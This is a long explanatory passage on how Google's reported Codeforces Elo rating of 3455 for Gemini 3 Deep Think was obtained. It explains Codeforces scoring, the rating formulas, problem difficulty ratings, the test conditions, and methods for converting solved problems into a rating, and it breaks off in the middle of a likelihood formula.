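# Gemini 3 Deep Think's Codeforces rating of 3455 (February 2026)

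## What did Google report, and what does a Codeforces rating measure?

Gemini 3 Deep Think is a reasoning mode for Google's Gemini models that uses more computation on each question than the ordinary model and explores several lines of thought in parallel. On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgraded version and reported that it had reached an Elo rating of 3455 on problems from Codeforces, a website that holds competitive programming contests. Contestants write programs that solve algorithmic problems under limits on contest time, running time and memory. An Elo rating measures skill, and the difference between two competitors' ratings gives the probability that one finishes ahead of the other. Fewer than ten active human competitors on Codeforces had a rating above 3455.

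Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reports the rating in a single line in a list of benchmark results. The list also includes scores of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Most of the announcement is about science and engineering. Google offered the new mode to subscribers of its Google AI Ultra plan and to selected researchers and companies.

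The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* lists Codeforces ratings for other models: 2512 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model without the Deep Think mode, and 2352 for Claude Opus 4.6, from the rival company Anthropic. The cell for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is blank. *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, attributes this to persistent timeouts when its staff sent the problems to OpenAI's servers. Google DeepMind computed all the ratings itself, including those for Claude and Deep Think, because it found no Codeforces numbers from the other developers and no official leaderboard. It calculated Deep Think's 3455 from 222 past problems, and the model never entered a rated contest.

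### A problem and a round

A contest problem is about a page long. It describes a situation, specifies the exact input format and what the program must print, gives a sample or two, and sets time and memory limits. In Theatre Square, the opening problem of the first Codeforces round, the task is to find how many square flagstones of side *a* are needed to cover a rectangular plaza of *n* by *m* metres without cutting any. The solution fits on one line: divide *n* by *a* and round up, do the same for *m*, and multiply the results. The dimensions can be as large as a billion, so the answer can reach 10^18, which does not fit in the 32-bit integers that many beginners use. A program that uses them prints the right answer for the sample but a wrong one for a large plaza.

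In harder problems, most of the difficulty comes from the time limit. For example, a contestant might have to count how many pairs in a list of 200,000 numbers add up to at most some value *k*. Checking every pair takes about 20 billion steps, too many for a limit of a second or two. A better program sorts the list, then works inward from both ends, and finishes in a few million steps. Near the top of the scale, contestants have to find this kind of shortcut for problems that may be unlike anything in a textbook, and then code it without a mistake.

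A round is a timed Codeforces contest, usually about two hours long. Contestants can see all the problems from the start, listed in rough order of difficulty. When a contestant submits a program, an automatic judge runs it on hidden tests, which are inputs the contestant has not seen. The judge accepts the program only if it prints a correct answer on every test and stays within the time and memory limits, and there is no partial credit for passing some of the tests.

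For the harder rounds, Codeforces uses its own scoring format, which judges programs in two stages. During the contest, the judge runs only some of the tests, called pretests. Codeforces originally described these in its rules as two to ten tests that typically leave out the largest inputs and the corner cases, so a Theatre Square program with the integer fault could have passed them. After the contest, the judge runs the full set on the programs that are still standing, and some fail when it is too late to fix them. Pretests have since become stronger. djm03178, a contestant who wrote a guide to the scoring, says that most programs that pass them now also pass the remaining tests.

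Contestants can also try to break each other's programs, which Codeforces calls hacking. Someone who has passed the pretests on a problem may lock it, giving up the right to resubmit, and then read other contestants' solutions in the same virtual room. They gain 100 points for an input that breaks one of those solutions and lose 50 for a failed attempt.

Speed counts too. In djm03178's notation, take a problem with an initial value of *x* points in a round of *d* minutes. A contestant who solves it at minute *t*, after *w* wrong submissions, receives

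max( 0.3·x , x − ⌊120·x·t / (250·d)⌋ − 50·w )

points, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. In a two-hour round a 1000-point problem loses 4 points a minute. Solving it at minute 10 brings 960 points, or 860 if two wrong submissions came first. A 2000-point problem loses 8 a minute, so the same correct program earns 1960 points at minute 5 and 1200 at minute 100. The value never sinks below 30% of the initial one, and wrong submissions cost nothing on a problem that the contestant never solves.

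Rounds for lower-rated entrants use a simpler ranking rule, borrowed from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). Contestants rank by the number of problems they solve, and ties go to the one with the smaller penalty. Each solved problem adds to the penalty the minute it was accepted, plus ten for each earlier wrong submission. For twelve hours after the round, anyone may try to hack any accepted program, and the judge then retests all the programs with the inputs from successful hacks.

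In both formats, points only rank the contestants. Codeforces ignores them once it has the final standings, as a commenter explained under the 2010 post in which Mike Mirzayanov, the site's founder, first described the rating. Winning by 3000 points therefore raises a contestant's rating exactly as much as winning by one point.

### Divisions and titles

Codeforces holds rounds in four divisions. Division 1 is for contestants rated 1900 and above. In 2018 MikeMirzayanov opened stand-alone Division 2 rounds to everyone below 2100 and added Division 3, which changes only the ratings of contestants under 1600. Division 4, for contestants under 1400, came later. A contest's division determines only the average difficulty of its problems. *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark that rates language models on Codeforces problems, notes that hard contests also contain easy problems.

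Each band of ratings also carries a title, most of them modelled on chess. The right-hand column places Google's three figures among them.

| Rating | Title | Google's figure for a model |
|---|---|---|
| below 1200 | Newbie | |
| 1200–1399 | Pupil | |
| 1400–1599 | Specialist | |
| 1600–1899 | Expert | |
| 1900–2099 | Candidate Master | |
| 2100–2299 | Master | |
| 2300–2399 | International Master | Claude Opus 4.6: 2352 |
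| 2400–2599 | Grandmaster | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 2512 |
| 2600–2999 | International Grandmaster | |
| 3000–3999 | Legendary Grandmaster | Deep Think: 3455 |
| 4000 and above | a title of the holder's own | |

Only 14 people qualified as Legendary Grandmasters when MikeMirzayanov moved the threshold to 3000 in 2018. He improvised the rank in the last row for Gennady Korotkevich, who competes as "tourist", when congratulating him on the first rating of 4000 in the history of the sport. Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026) placed Google's number well inside the Legendary Grandmaster range and asked whether anybody with early access had tried the model on recent Division 1 rounds.

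### How a contestant's rating moves

Chess federations adopted the Elo system around 1960 for games between two players. Codeforces needed a version for contests with thousands of entrants, and MikeMirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System*, published the one it uses. Everything starts from pairs. If contestant *i* has rating *ri* and contestant *j* has rating *rj*, the probability that *i* finishes ahead of *j* is

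P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rj − ri)/400)).

Two contestants with equal ratings each have a 0.5 probability of finishing ahead of the other. A contestant who is 200 points stronger finishes ahead with probability 0.76, and one who is 400 points stronger with probability 0.91. Each 400 points multiply the odds of finishing ahead by ten. If the models were contestants with those ratings, Deep Think's 943-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro Preview would mean odds of about 230 to 1, and its 1103-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 would mean about 570 to 1.

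The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's Codeforces rating would not change any of its predictions. A rating of 3455 therefore indicates skill only relative to the other people rated, unlike a 100-metre time, which measures performance on a fixed scale.

After a round, Codeforces compares a contestant's actual place with their *seed*, the place predicted from the entrants' ratings. The seed is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other entrant finishes ahead of the contestant. Codeforces then takes the geometric mean of the seed and the actual place (the square root of their product), which lies between the two, somewhat nearer the better one. It finds the rating *R* at which the contestant's seed would have equalled that mean, and moves the contestant's rating halfway to *R*.

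A field of four is small enough to work by hand. Let the entrants have ratings of 2400, 2000, 2000 and 1600, and follow one of the two at 2000. The strongest entrant finishes ahead of this player with probability 0.91, the equal with 0.5 and the weakest with 0.09. These sum to 1.5, so the seed is 2.5, midway between second and third. Now suppose the player wins. The geometric mean of 2.5 and 1 is about 1.58. A contestant with a seed of 1.58 against these three opponents would need a rating of about 2410. The distance from 2000 is 410, half of it is 205, and the winner goes to about 2205. If the favourite comes second, the other 2000 player third and the weakest last, the whole calculation looks like this:

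| Rating before | Seed | Place | Geometric mean | R | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1.19 | 2 | 1.54 | 2186 | −107 |
| 2000 | 2.50 | 1 | 1.58 | 2410 | +205 |
| 2000 | 2.50 | 3 | 2.74 | 1900 | −50 |
| 1600 | 3.81 | 4 | 3.90 | 1474 | −63 |

The player rated 1600 finished almost exactly where the ratings predicted but still loses 63 points because the field is so small. At the bottom of a list of four, a large change in rating shifts the expected place only slightly, so a small gap between expected and actual place corresponds to a large gap in rating.

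Taking the geometric mean of the seed and the actual place keeps the target rating finite, even for the winner of a round. A performance rating, by contrast, is the rating at which a contestant's expected place would equal their actual place. The winner has no such rating, because the expected place, or seed, is 1 plus a sum of probabilities and stays above 1 however high the rating.

Near the top of the scale, even finishing second can lower a player's rating. In MikeMirzayanov's example, before a Division 1 round in 2015, tourist had a rating of 3503 and a seed (predicted place) of about 1.7, while Petr Mitrichev, at 3029, had a seed of about 10.7. Tourist would have lost points by finishing second, because the geometric mean of 1.7 and 2 is 1.84, which is worse than his seed. Only a win could raise his rating. A human reaches and keeps a rating of around 3455 by repeatedly finishing first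 or very close to it in strong fields.

Codeforces then makes two corrections to limit rating inflation. The first shifts all the raw changes equally so that their sum is just below zero. In the table they sum to about −15, so everyone gets roughly 3 points back. The second lowers everyone's result, by at most about 10 points, if a group of the highest-rated entrants has gained points in total. MikeMirzayanov worried that the highest ratings would otherwise keep climbing. Commenters have disputed whether this works, and one said in 2018 that he had proved that the reasoning behind it leads to inflation.

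Since 2020, Codeforces has displayed a new account's rating as 0 while using 1400 in its calculations, as MikeMirzayanov explained when he made the change. The site adds fixed bonuses of 500, 350, 250, 150, 100 and 50 points to the displayed rating over the first six rounds, so before the sixth round the displayed rating is lower than the one used in the calculation. Someone who registers and reads the problems but submits nothing keeps their old rating, and commenters have complained for years that people use this to skip rounds that don't suit them.

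Google estimated where Deep Think would fall on the human scale rather than calculating its rating through this process. The model has no history of rounds, and so no seeds or half-steps. Making such an estimate requires knowing how hard the problems were.

### Ratings for problems

Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as contestants. When MikeMirzayanov introduced these problem ratings, he explained that in a typical round, a contestant has a 0.5 probability of solving a problem whose rating equals their own. The formula for two contestants also applies here, with the problem's rating in place of the opponent's, so the probability is about 0.76 for a problem rated 200 points below the contestant and 0.91 for one rated 400 points below.

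Official problem ratings run from 800 to 3500 in steps of 100. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming* (2026), a study of how models' success varies with problem type, roughly matches these ratings to contest divisions. Problems rated up to 1400 are standard for Divisions 3 and 4, those from 1400 to 1900 for Division 2, and harder ones for Division 1. A contestant rated 3455 should solve a problem rated 3000 about 93% of the time and one rated 3500 about 44% of the time.

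MikeMirzayanov's announcement does not include the calculation behind the official numbers, and several readers asked for it. Two years earlier, the users chenmark and yj12 had published a method in *Rating the Difficulty of Codeforces Problems* (2016). They treat the problem as an imaginary contestant who finishes behind everyone who solved it and ahead of everyone who did not. They then look for the rating that would put this contestant in that position, which in practice is the rating at which the formula predicts as many solvers as the round had.

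chenmark and yj12 give an example with ten contestants who are all rated 2000. A problem that five of them solve is rated 2000, one that seven solve is rated 1852, and one that nine solve is rated 1618. If seven in ten solve a problem, a contestant rated 2000 has a 0.7 probability of solving it, which under the formula puts the problem's rating about 147 points below the contestant's. The formula gives no finite rating for a problem that everyone or no one solved, so chenmark and yj12 assign 0 in the first case and 5000 in the second.

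The method uses the number of solvers and the ratings of the whole field, but not which entrants solved the problem. In the earlier example of four players rated 2400, 2000, 2000 and 1600, the formula gives an expected 0.91 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.09 = 2 solvers for a problem rated 2000. Any problem that exactly two of them solve therefore gets a rating of 2000, even if the solvers are the player rated 1600 and one of the players rated 2000.

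It also assumes that everyone attempted each problem. chenmark and yj12 acknowledge that contestants attempt the early problems far more often than the late ones, so a late problem can look harder than it is because few people got to it. When Division 1 and Division 2 rounds share a problem, they found that its two ratings track each other closely, but the one from Division 1 tends to be lower. This may be partly because Division 2 contestants reach the shared problems later in their set, with less time left. They also identify a bias in the opposite direction. People who solve nothing do not count as participants, which makes problem ratings too low, especially in rounds with a hard first problem.

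Within days, readers of MikeMirzayanov's announcement gave their own examples. One said that "Monsters and Potions", from a team contest, was rated 2500 only because its statement was long and nobody bothered to read it; he put its true difficulty at 1500. Another was surprised to find Theatre Square at 1300. A third, who had tried out the formula, thought its probabilities were too extreme, because contestants learn during the round only whether they have passed the pretests. These comments are not a systematic study, but an error of several hundred points on a single problem seems quite possible, so a rating based on many problems is more reliable than one based on a few.

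All of these numbers describe performance in a timed round. A contestant rated 3000 has a 50% chance of solving a 3000-rated problem during a contest, with four or five other problems to work on in the same two hours. The same contestant might solve it nine times in ten with a free weekend. Researchers who use the scale to test AI do not always take the time limit into account. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a benchmark that olympiad medallists helped to analyse, explicitly defines the 50% chance as that of solving the problem in the contest. CodeElo defines it as a 50% chance of passing the problem "the first time they see it". *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) defines it as a 50% chance of solving the problem and does not mention time. The difference hardly matters for human contestants, since they were in the round. A model works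 under some other budget, so if its rating matches a problem's rating, the model solves under that budget what a strong human solves within the contest's time limit.

Google judged difficulty partly by ratings from clist.by, a separate site that collects contests from many platforms and rates their problems itself. It kept problems rated above 1500 there, to select those of at least medium difficulty. Codeforces users like clist.by because it publishes ratings right after a contest, while the official ones can be slow to appear, and because it doesn't round ratings to hundreds or limit them to between 800 and 3500. Within that range, users find the two sites' ratings close.

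Less is public about how clist calculates its ratings. The site's maintainer, aropan, posts updates in a Codeforces thread that gives no formula, but his replies to complaints make it clear that the ratings depend on the contest standings when they are calculated. One user saw two problems from a round rated 3500 and another rated 2500, then found normal values a day later; aropan guessed that the site had used outdated standings. When someone else questioned a rating of 2800 for the problem "Cutting Game", aropan suspected that the cause was the twelve-hour hacking phase, which changes the standings after the contest ends.

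Clist's lack of a ceiling on problem ratings matters more for a contestant rated 3455 than for almost any human. The official scale rates every problem at or above 3500 as 3500, and a contestant at 3455 is expected to solve a problem with that rating 44% of the time. If clist rates the same problem 3800, the expected rate falls to 12%.

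## What was tested, and under what conditions?

Google DeepMind describes the Codeforces test in two sentences of its evaluation document. The 222 problems came from all the Codeforces contests held from April to October 2025, and Deep Think had one attempt at each. The other public details about the conditions come from general remarks elsewhere in the document and from the notes in a results table. The contests were over and their solutions were on the web, so Deep Think's training data may have included the problems or their solutions (known as contamination).

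A single attempt, often written pass@1, means that only one submitted program per problem counts. Human contestants can resubmit after a rejection and lose only 50 points, so Google's rule is stricter on this point. Google DeepMind also used default sampling settings. A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, so a second run on the same problem would produce a different program, which might fail where the first one passed. On its smaller benchmarks, Google DeepMind averaged over four runs for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and eight runs for the three theory problems of the physics olympiad. It mentions no averaging for Codeforces, so each of the 222 verdicts apparently rests on one program.

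In the results table on Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, the note beside Codeforces reads "No tools, Elo". "No tools" means that the model answers without running code or searching the web, so Deep Think could not compile its program or try it on the sample input, which human contestants routinely do. Subscribers may get a different set-up. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), which introduced an earlier version, Deep Think in the app automatically works with code execution and Google Search.

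Google DeepMind ran the comparison models at strong settings, with "high" thinking for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and "max" for Claude Opus 4.6. It accessed Claude through Anthropic's API. In the same evaluation, it dropped Claude's results on the mathematics and chemistry olympiads because the model returned empty responses. It does not mention empty responses on Codeforces, or how it would have counted them. If Claude returned any there and they were counted as failures, its rating of 2352 is too low.

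### Details that Google did not publish

Nobody outside Google can recompute the 3455 rating from what the company has published. There is more than one formula for turning solved and unsolved problems into a rating, and Google DeepMind does not say which it used. It also does not list the 222 problems or say how many Deep Think solved, so readers cannot tell how hard the unsolved ones were.

It is also unclear who judged the programs. Google may have submitted them to Codeforces or run them on its own machines against a set of tests, and weak tests would accept programs that Codeforces rejects. A local judge can be very accurate. The one used in *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) ran the official tests for 73 recent Codeforces problems and agreed with Codeforces on 99% of submissions. The disagreements all involved programs that ran close to the time limit, where a difference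 in machine speed changed the verdict. Google has not reported any such comparison.

The programming language also matters. An algorithm usually runs many times faster in C++ than in Python, so a correct solution can pass in C++ but time out in Python. Zhou and colleagues required C++, while Google DeepMind does not specify a language.

Google has not said how long the February 2026 version of Deep Think worked on each contest problem or how much computation it used. The name "Deep Think" does not indicate either, because in 2025 Google used it for two variants of Gemini 2.5. One took hours over complex mathematics problems and reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other was fast enough for everyday use and reached bronze level on the same problems.

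Finally, Google gave no margin of error. Zhou and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 3049 to 3655 for their best result on 73 problems, a rating of 3256. Google's test had three times as many problems, which should make its interval narrower, but how much narrower depends on the missing details.

### How Deep Think works

Google has described Deep Think only in outline. It builds on how ordinary reasoning models work. Before answering, these models write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, and each piece becomes input for the next. According to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk by Jack Rae, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, this loop can run for thousands or tens of thousands of steps, and the model can learn how long to continue. It learns this through reinforcement learning. After its initial training, the model attempts many tasks and receives a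 positive or negative reward depending on whether it solved them.

Deep Think runs several chains of thought in parallel. In TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025), Rae describes deeper chains of thought together with parallel ones "that can integrate with each other". On a mathematics problem, one chain might attempt a proof by contradiction while others try Rolle's theorem or Newton's inequalities, and the system can revise or combine these ideas before answering. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes the olympiad version in much the same way.

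Combining chains, rather than just choosing one, could mean taking a faster data structure from one chain and the correct handling of a corner case from another when solving a contest problem. Google has not published how many chains Deep Think runs, when they exchange results or how it produces the final answer from them.

Google says it also trained its models with new reinforcement learning techniques that encourage them to use the extended reasoning paths. For the olympiad version, Luong and Lockhart add that the training could use more data from multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. Their team also gave the model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and included general hints about olympiad problems in its instructions. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a set of research case studies, describes a Google-internal version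 that adds a long series of calls to verify the output. Google has not said which of the additions in these specialised variants the February 2026 version shares.

Google's system for the 2025 ICPC World Finals, which performed at gold-medal level, worked under quite different conditions. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes several Gemini agents that each propose a solution, run code and tests in a terminal, and then improve the solutions based on all the attempts. Running a program can reveal that it prints a wrong answer on the sample or takes ten seconds on a large input, and the agent can then fix it before submitting. In the test behind the 3455 rating, Deep Think had to find such faults by reasoning about the code. The two systems' training may still overlap. During reinforcement learning,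 Lin and Cheng's team had Gemini write code for some of the hardest problems programmers have faced and learn from feedback on the results.

### How much search can one submission contain?

The single-attempt rule limits what a system submits. It places no limit on what the system generates beforehand. Suppose that it writes *k* candidate programs for a problem, and that each is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. If a perfect selector submits a correct candidate whenever there is one, the single submission succeeds with probability

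1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance that one candidate is correct | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| 20% | 59% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On problems where a model writes a correct program one time in five, generating 16 candidates and always selecting a correct one if it exists would raise the success rate from 20% to about 97%. That multiplies the odds of success by about 138, which is equivalent to about 860 Elo points. When *p*, the chance that a single program is correct, is very small, *k* candidates multiply the odds by roughly *k*, so 16 candidates add about 480 points.

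Real candidates are not independent, because they come from the same model. If it misreads the statement or lacks the key idea, it will tend to fail the same way each time. The chance of success also varies from problem to problem, so the formula can't be applied to an average. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model without the Deep Think mode, write 20 programs for each of their 73 Codeforces problems, rated roughly 2000 to 3100. The judge accepted 80% of the programs. If *p* were 0.8 on every problem, 20 programs would almost always include a correct one, but on three problems all 20 failed. On a harder set of 119 olympiad-training problems, 49% of the programs were correct. Using 0.49 as *p*, the formula gives at least one correct program in 20 on nearly every problem, but this happened on 76% of them.

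The system also has to identify a correct program without seeing the hidden tests. When Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini whether individual programs were correct, it approved 96% of the correct ones but rejected only 62% of the wrong ones. It did better when given a correct and a wrong program for the same problem, picking the correct one 86% of the time. They therefore had it compare each candidate with four others chosen at random, and ranked the candidates from the results using the Bradley–Terry method, which uses the same kind of formula as Elo ratings. The top-ranked program was correct on 92% of the Codeforces problems and 61% of the harder set. A perfect selector would have reached 96% and 76%.

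OpenDeepThink, the full procedure, also improves the candidates. It discards the bottom quarter of the ranking and has the model rewrite the rest, using the criticisms from the comparisons. The top quarter also stay in the pool unchanged. After three generations and a final ranking with more comparisons, the top program was correct on 96% of the Codeforces problems and 75% of the harder set. A single submission takes about 285 calls to the model: 20 for the first candidates, 55 for each generation and 100 for the final comparisons. Most of these can run at the same time, so the whole procedure would take about 27 minutes.

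Zhou and colleagues estimate that this procedure raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's Codeforces rating by 405 points, from 2851 to 3256. The model had no access to tools or hidden tests, and one program was submitted per problem. A procedure like this would therefore satisfy every condition Google has published for its own test. It is not known whether Deep Think does anything similar.

This kind of search seems to help mainly on problems the model already solves occasionally. In runs with two weaker Gemini models, 17 problems had no correct initial candidates, and the share of correct candidates never rose above 5% on any of them.

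### The gap to Gemini 3 Pro

Deep Think's 943-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro Preview may reflect a change in the underlying model as well as extra computation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting that improves problem solving while answering. But a week after the announcement, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* calls it the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the new Deep Think results. The product page now attributes the 3455 to "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think".

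A rating for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 222 problems would separate the effect of the new base model from that of Deep Think, but Google has not published one. The best substitute is LiveCodeBench Pro, which takes its problems from Codeforces and other contests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists LiveCodeBench Pro ratings of 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhou and colleagues cite a further gain of 411 points for Deep Think. The new base model therefore accounts for 448 of the 859 points gained on that benchmark, slightly more than half.

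If the base model added the same 448 points on Google's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 2960 there, and Deep Think would add almost 500. This estimate is rough because gaps measured on one set of problems may not hold on another. Some of those 500 points may come from training the model to use parallel chains. But OpenDeepThink raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating by 405 points without further training, so computation alone could plausibly account for most of those 500 points.

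On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, the base model accounts for a larger share of the gain. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.1% and the new Deep Think 84.6%, so 46 of the 53.5 percentage points came with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) reported 45.1% for the December 2025 version of Deep Think, which used the old model, even with code execution.

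The improvement in the base model does not seem to come from longer reasoning either. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well above its predecessor on a broad set of benchmarks while generating about as much text. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he at first took the February upgrade for a better way of running Gemini 3 Pro. The size of the jumps made more sense to him once he learned that the base model was new.

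### What did it cost?

Google has not published the cost of the Codeforces test. The closest available figures are for ARC-AGI-2, for which the ARC Prize Foundation publishes costs along with scores. *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives $13.62 per task for Deep Think and $0.96 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* gives $0.81 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new base model, scored 46 percentage points higher than Gemini 3 Pro for 15 cents more per task, and the Deep Think mode added another 7.5 points for a further $12.66.

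The $13.62 cost per ARC puzzle would buy about 1.1 million output tokens (words or parts of words) at Gemini 3.1 Pro's list price of $12 per million. Google may price Deep Think differently, so this is only a rough guide to how much text the mode might generate for one puzzle. At the same rate, all 222 Codeforces problems would have cost about $3,000. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because hard contest problems call for a different kind of work from ARC's puzzles, which use small coloured grids.

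Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that developers should account for the computation spent on answering whenever they measure a model's capability. He suggests measuring, for instance, how well a model performs with $1,000 of computation and a good set-up around it, and he credits ARC-AGI with already taking this approach. His point also applies to the 3455 rating, since a system that reaches it for $1 per problem is far more useful than one that needs $1,000.

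More computation does not help on every kind of task. In the cybersecurity tests reported in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once the testers accounted for running costs. Even with a great deal of computation, the results gave no sign that Deep Think made the model more capable in cybersecurity.

The ARC-AGI-2 prices also come from a time when models were improving quickly. In August 2026, six months after the Deep Think upgrade, Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's smaller and faster models, matched Deep Think's 84.6% in ARC Prize's *Results*.

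## How can solved and unsolved problems be turned into a rating?

Google's test gave 222 verdicts, each an acceptance or a rejection, and Google converted them into a rating of 3455. Researchers do this in one of two ways. A rank-based estimate inserts the model's simulated score into the human standings of past rounds and finds the rating that matches the resulting rank. A problem-based estimate uses only which problems the model solved and those problems' ratings.

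The percentage of problems solved is not enough to produce a rating, because it depends on how hard the problems are. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that call for "two pointers" (the method of the earlier pair-counting example) but only 37% of those that call for a segment tree, a structure for answering questions about stretches of a list. The two-pointer problems had an average rating of 1777, and the segment-tree problems 2629. The benchmark's calculation adjusts for this difference and rates the model 1923 on two pointers and 2495 on segment trees, so the model is stronger on segment trees even though it solved a smaller share of those problems.

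### Placing a model in the human standings

*CodeElo* sets out the rank-based method that several later papers follow. For each past round, a bot submits the model's programs to Codeforces, which judges them on its own hidden tests. The benchmark then calculates the score that the model would have had and finds its place *m* among the *n* human contestants. If contestant *i* has rating *ri*, the model's rating for that round is the value of *r* that satisfies

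m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − ri)/400)),

where the sum runs over all *n* humans. Each term is the probability that one contestant finishes ahead of the model. The sum falls steadily as *r* rises, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. The final rating is the average over all the rounds.

If a model joins the earlier field of four, rated 2400, 2000, 2000 and 1600, and finishes second, the four probabilities must sum to 2. At *r* = 2000 they are 0.91, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.09, which sum to 2, so the model's rating is 2000. If the model beats everyone, the probabilities must sum to 1, which gives a rating of about 2286.

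*CodeElo*'s equation omits the 1 that Codeforces adds to this sum when it calculates a seed. With the 1 included, second place in the example would give a rating of 2286 instead of 2000, and first place would have no finite rating. The omission makes almost no difference in the middle of a field of thousands, but at the top it lowers the model's rating by at least 120 points for second place and at least 18 for tenth.

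The method needs a score, which depends on time and wrong submissions. *CodeElo* assumes the model submits everything within the first minute, so each problem keeps its full initial value, while human contestants lose points every minute. *LiveCodeBench Pro* objects that this assumption of infinite typing speed gives models an unearned 200 to 300 points. *CodeElo* allows up to eight attempts per problem and deducts the usual penalty for each failure before the first success.

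When a model writes eight programs independently, they have no natural order, so it is unclear how many failures came "before" the first success. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a paper on small language models from the chip maker Nvidia, use an expected number instead. If *k* of *N* programs are correct and every order is equally likely, the expected number of wrong submissions before the first correct one is

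(N − k) / (k + 1).

The *k* correct programs divide the sequence into *k* + 1 stretches, and each wrong program is equally likely to fall into any of them. Only wrong programs in the first stretch incur a penalty. With three correct programs out of eight, the expected number of wrong programs in that stretch is 5/4, for a penalty of 62.5 points in a regular round or 12.5 minutes in a round with ICPC rules.

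If one program out of eight is correct, the model makes 3.5 wrong submissions on average before submitting it. These lose 175 points, so the model still scores 825 on a 1000-point problem. A problem that the model solves once in eight tries therefore counts for nearly as much as one that it solves every time. Under Google's single-attempt rule, the model would usually score nothing on such a problem.

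Wang and colleagues averaged over 51 rounds from January to July 2025. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of estimate for a system of cooperating AI agents on 12 rounds, but the system worked through each contest in one session within the official time limit.

Averaging also makes the result steadier than a human's rating. Under the halfway rule that Codeforces uses, a rating always depends mostly on the last few rounds. If the rounds are independent, that rating has a third of the variance of a single round (*CodeElo* says it has the full variance), while an average over *k* rounds has 1/*k* of the variance. For most models in *CodeElo*, the standard deviation was 300 to 500 points from round to round, and about 50 for the average over 54 rounds.

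### Winning against a weak field

A rank-based estimate can only compare a model with the people who entered the round. The effect is plain in the round-by-round results of Wang and colleagues and of Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, which applies the same method to a later Nvidia model. These are some of their figures for models that worked without tools:

| Source | Round | Model's place | Rating for the round |
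|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Division 4 | 1st of 28,033 | 1522 |
| Wang and colleagues | Division 3 | 1st of 24,140 | 1699 |
| Yang and colleagues | Division 2 | 1st of 18,823 | 2198 |
| Yang and colleagues | Division 2 | 2nd of 21,232 | 2198 |
| Yang and colleagues | Division 1 | 24th of 653 | 3057 |
| Yang and colleagues | open to all | 4th of 11,206 | 3830 |

First place among more than 28,000 people in Division 4 is worth less than half as much as fourth place in an open round.

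The calculation apparently caps ratings from the lower divisions at roughly 100 points above the division's rating limit, because the equation alone can't explain them. A contestant rated 1900 has a 15% chance of finishing ahead of a model rated 2198, so about 15 out of a hundred such contestants would be expected to do so. A model would need a rating well above 2198 to expect first place in a large Division 2 field. However, the winners' ratings all lie near the apparent cap, and first and second place in two different rounds earn exactly the same rating.

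Such a cap greatly affects an average. Of the 40 rounds that Yang and colleagues used, 29 were for Division 2. A model that won all 29 would get about 2200 for each. To average 3455 overall, it would need to average more than 6700 in the other 11, far above any rating a human has had.

### Treating each problem as an opponent

In a problem-based estimate, the model plays one match against each problem. It wins if the judge accepts its program and loses otherwise. *LiveCodeBench Pro* uses the Elo formula for these matches: a model with rating *r* solves a problem rated *di* with probability

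pi = 1 / (1 + 10^((di − r)/400)).

Suppose first that all the problems have the same rating *d*. Under the formula, a model that solves half of them has a rating of *d*, one that solves three quarters is 191 points above *d*, and one that solves 99% is 798 points above.

With problems of different ratings, the estimate is the *r* that makes the observed pattern of successes and failures most probable. Let *yi* be 1 if the model solved problem *i* and 0 if it did not. The logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern is

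L(r) = Σ [ yi · ln pi + (1 − yi) · ln(1 − pi) ].

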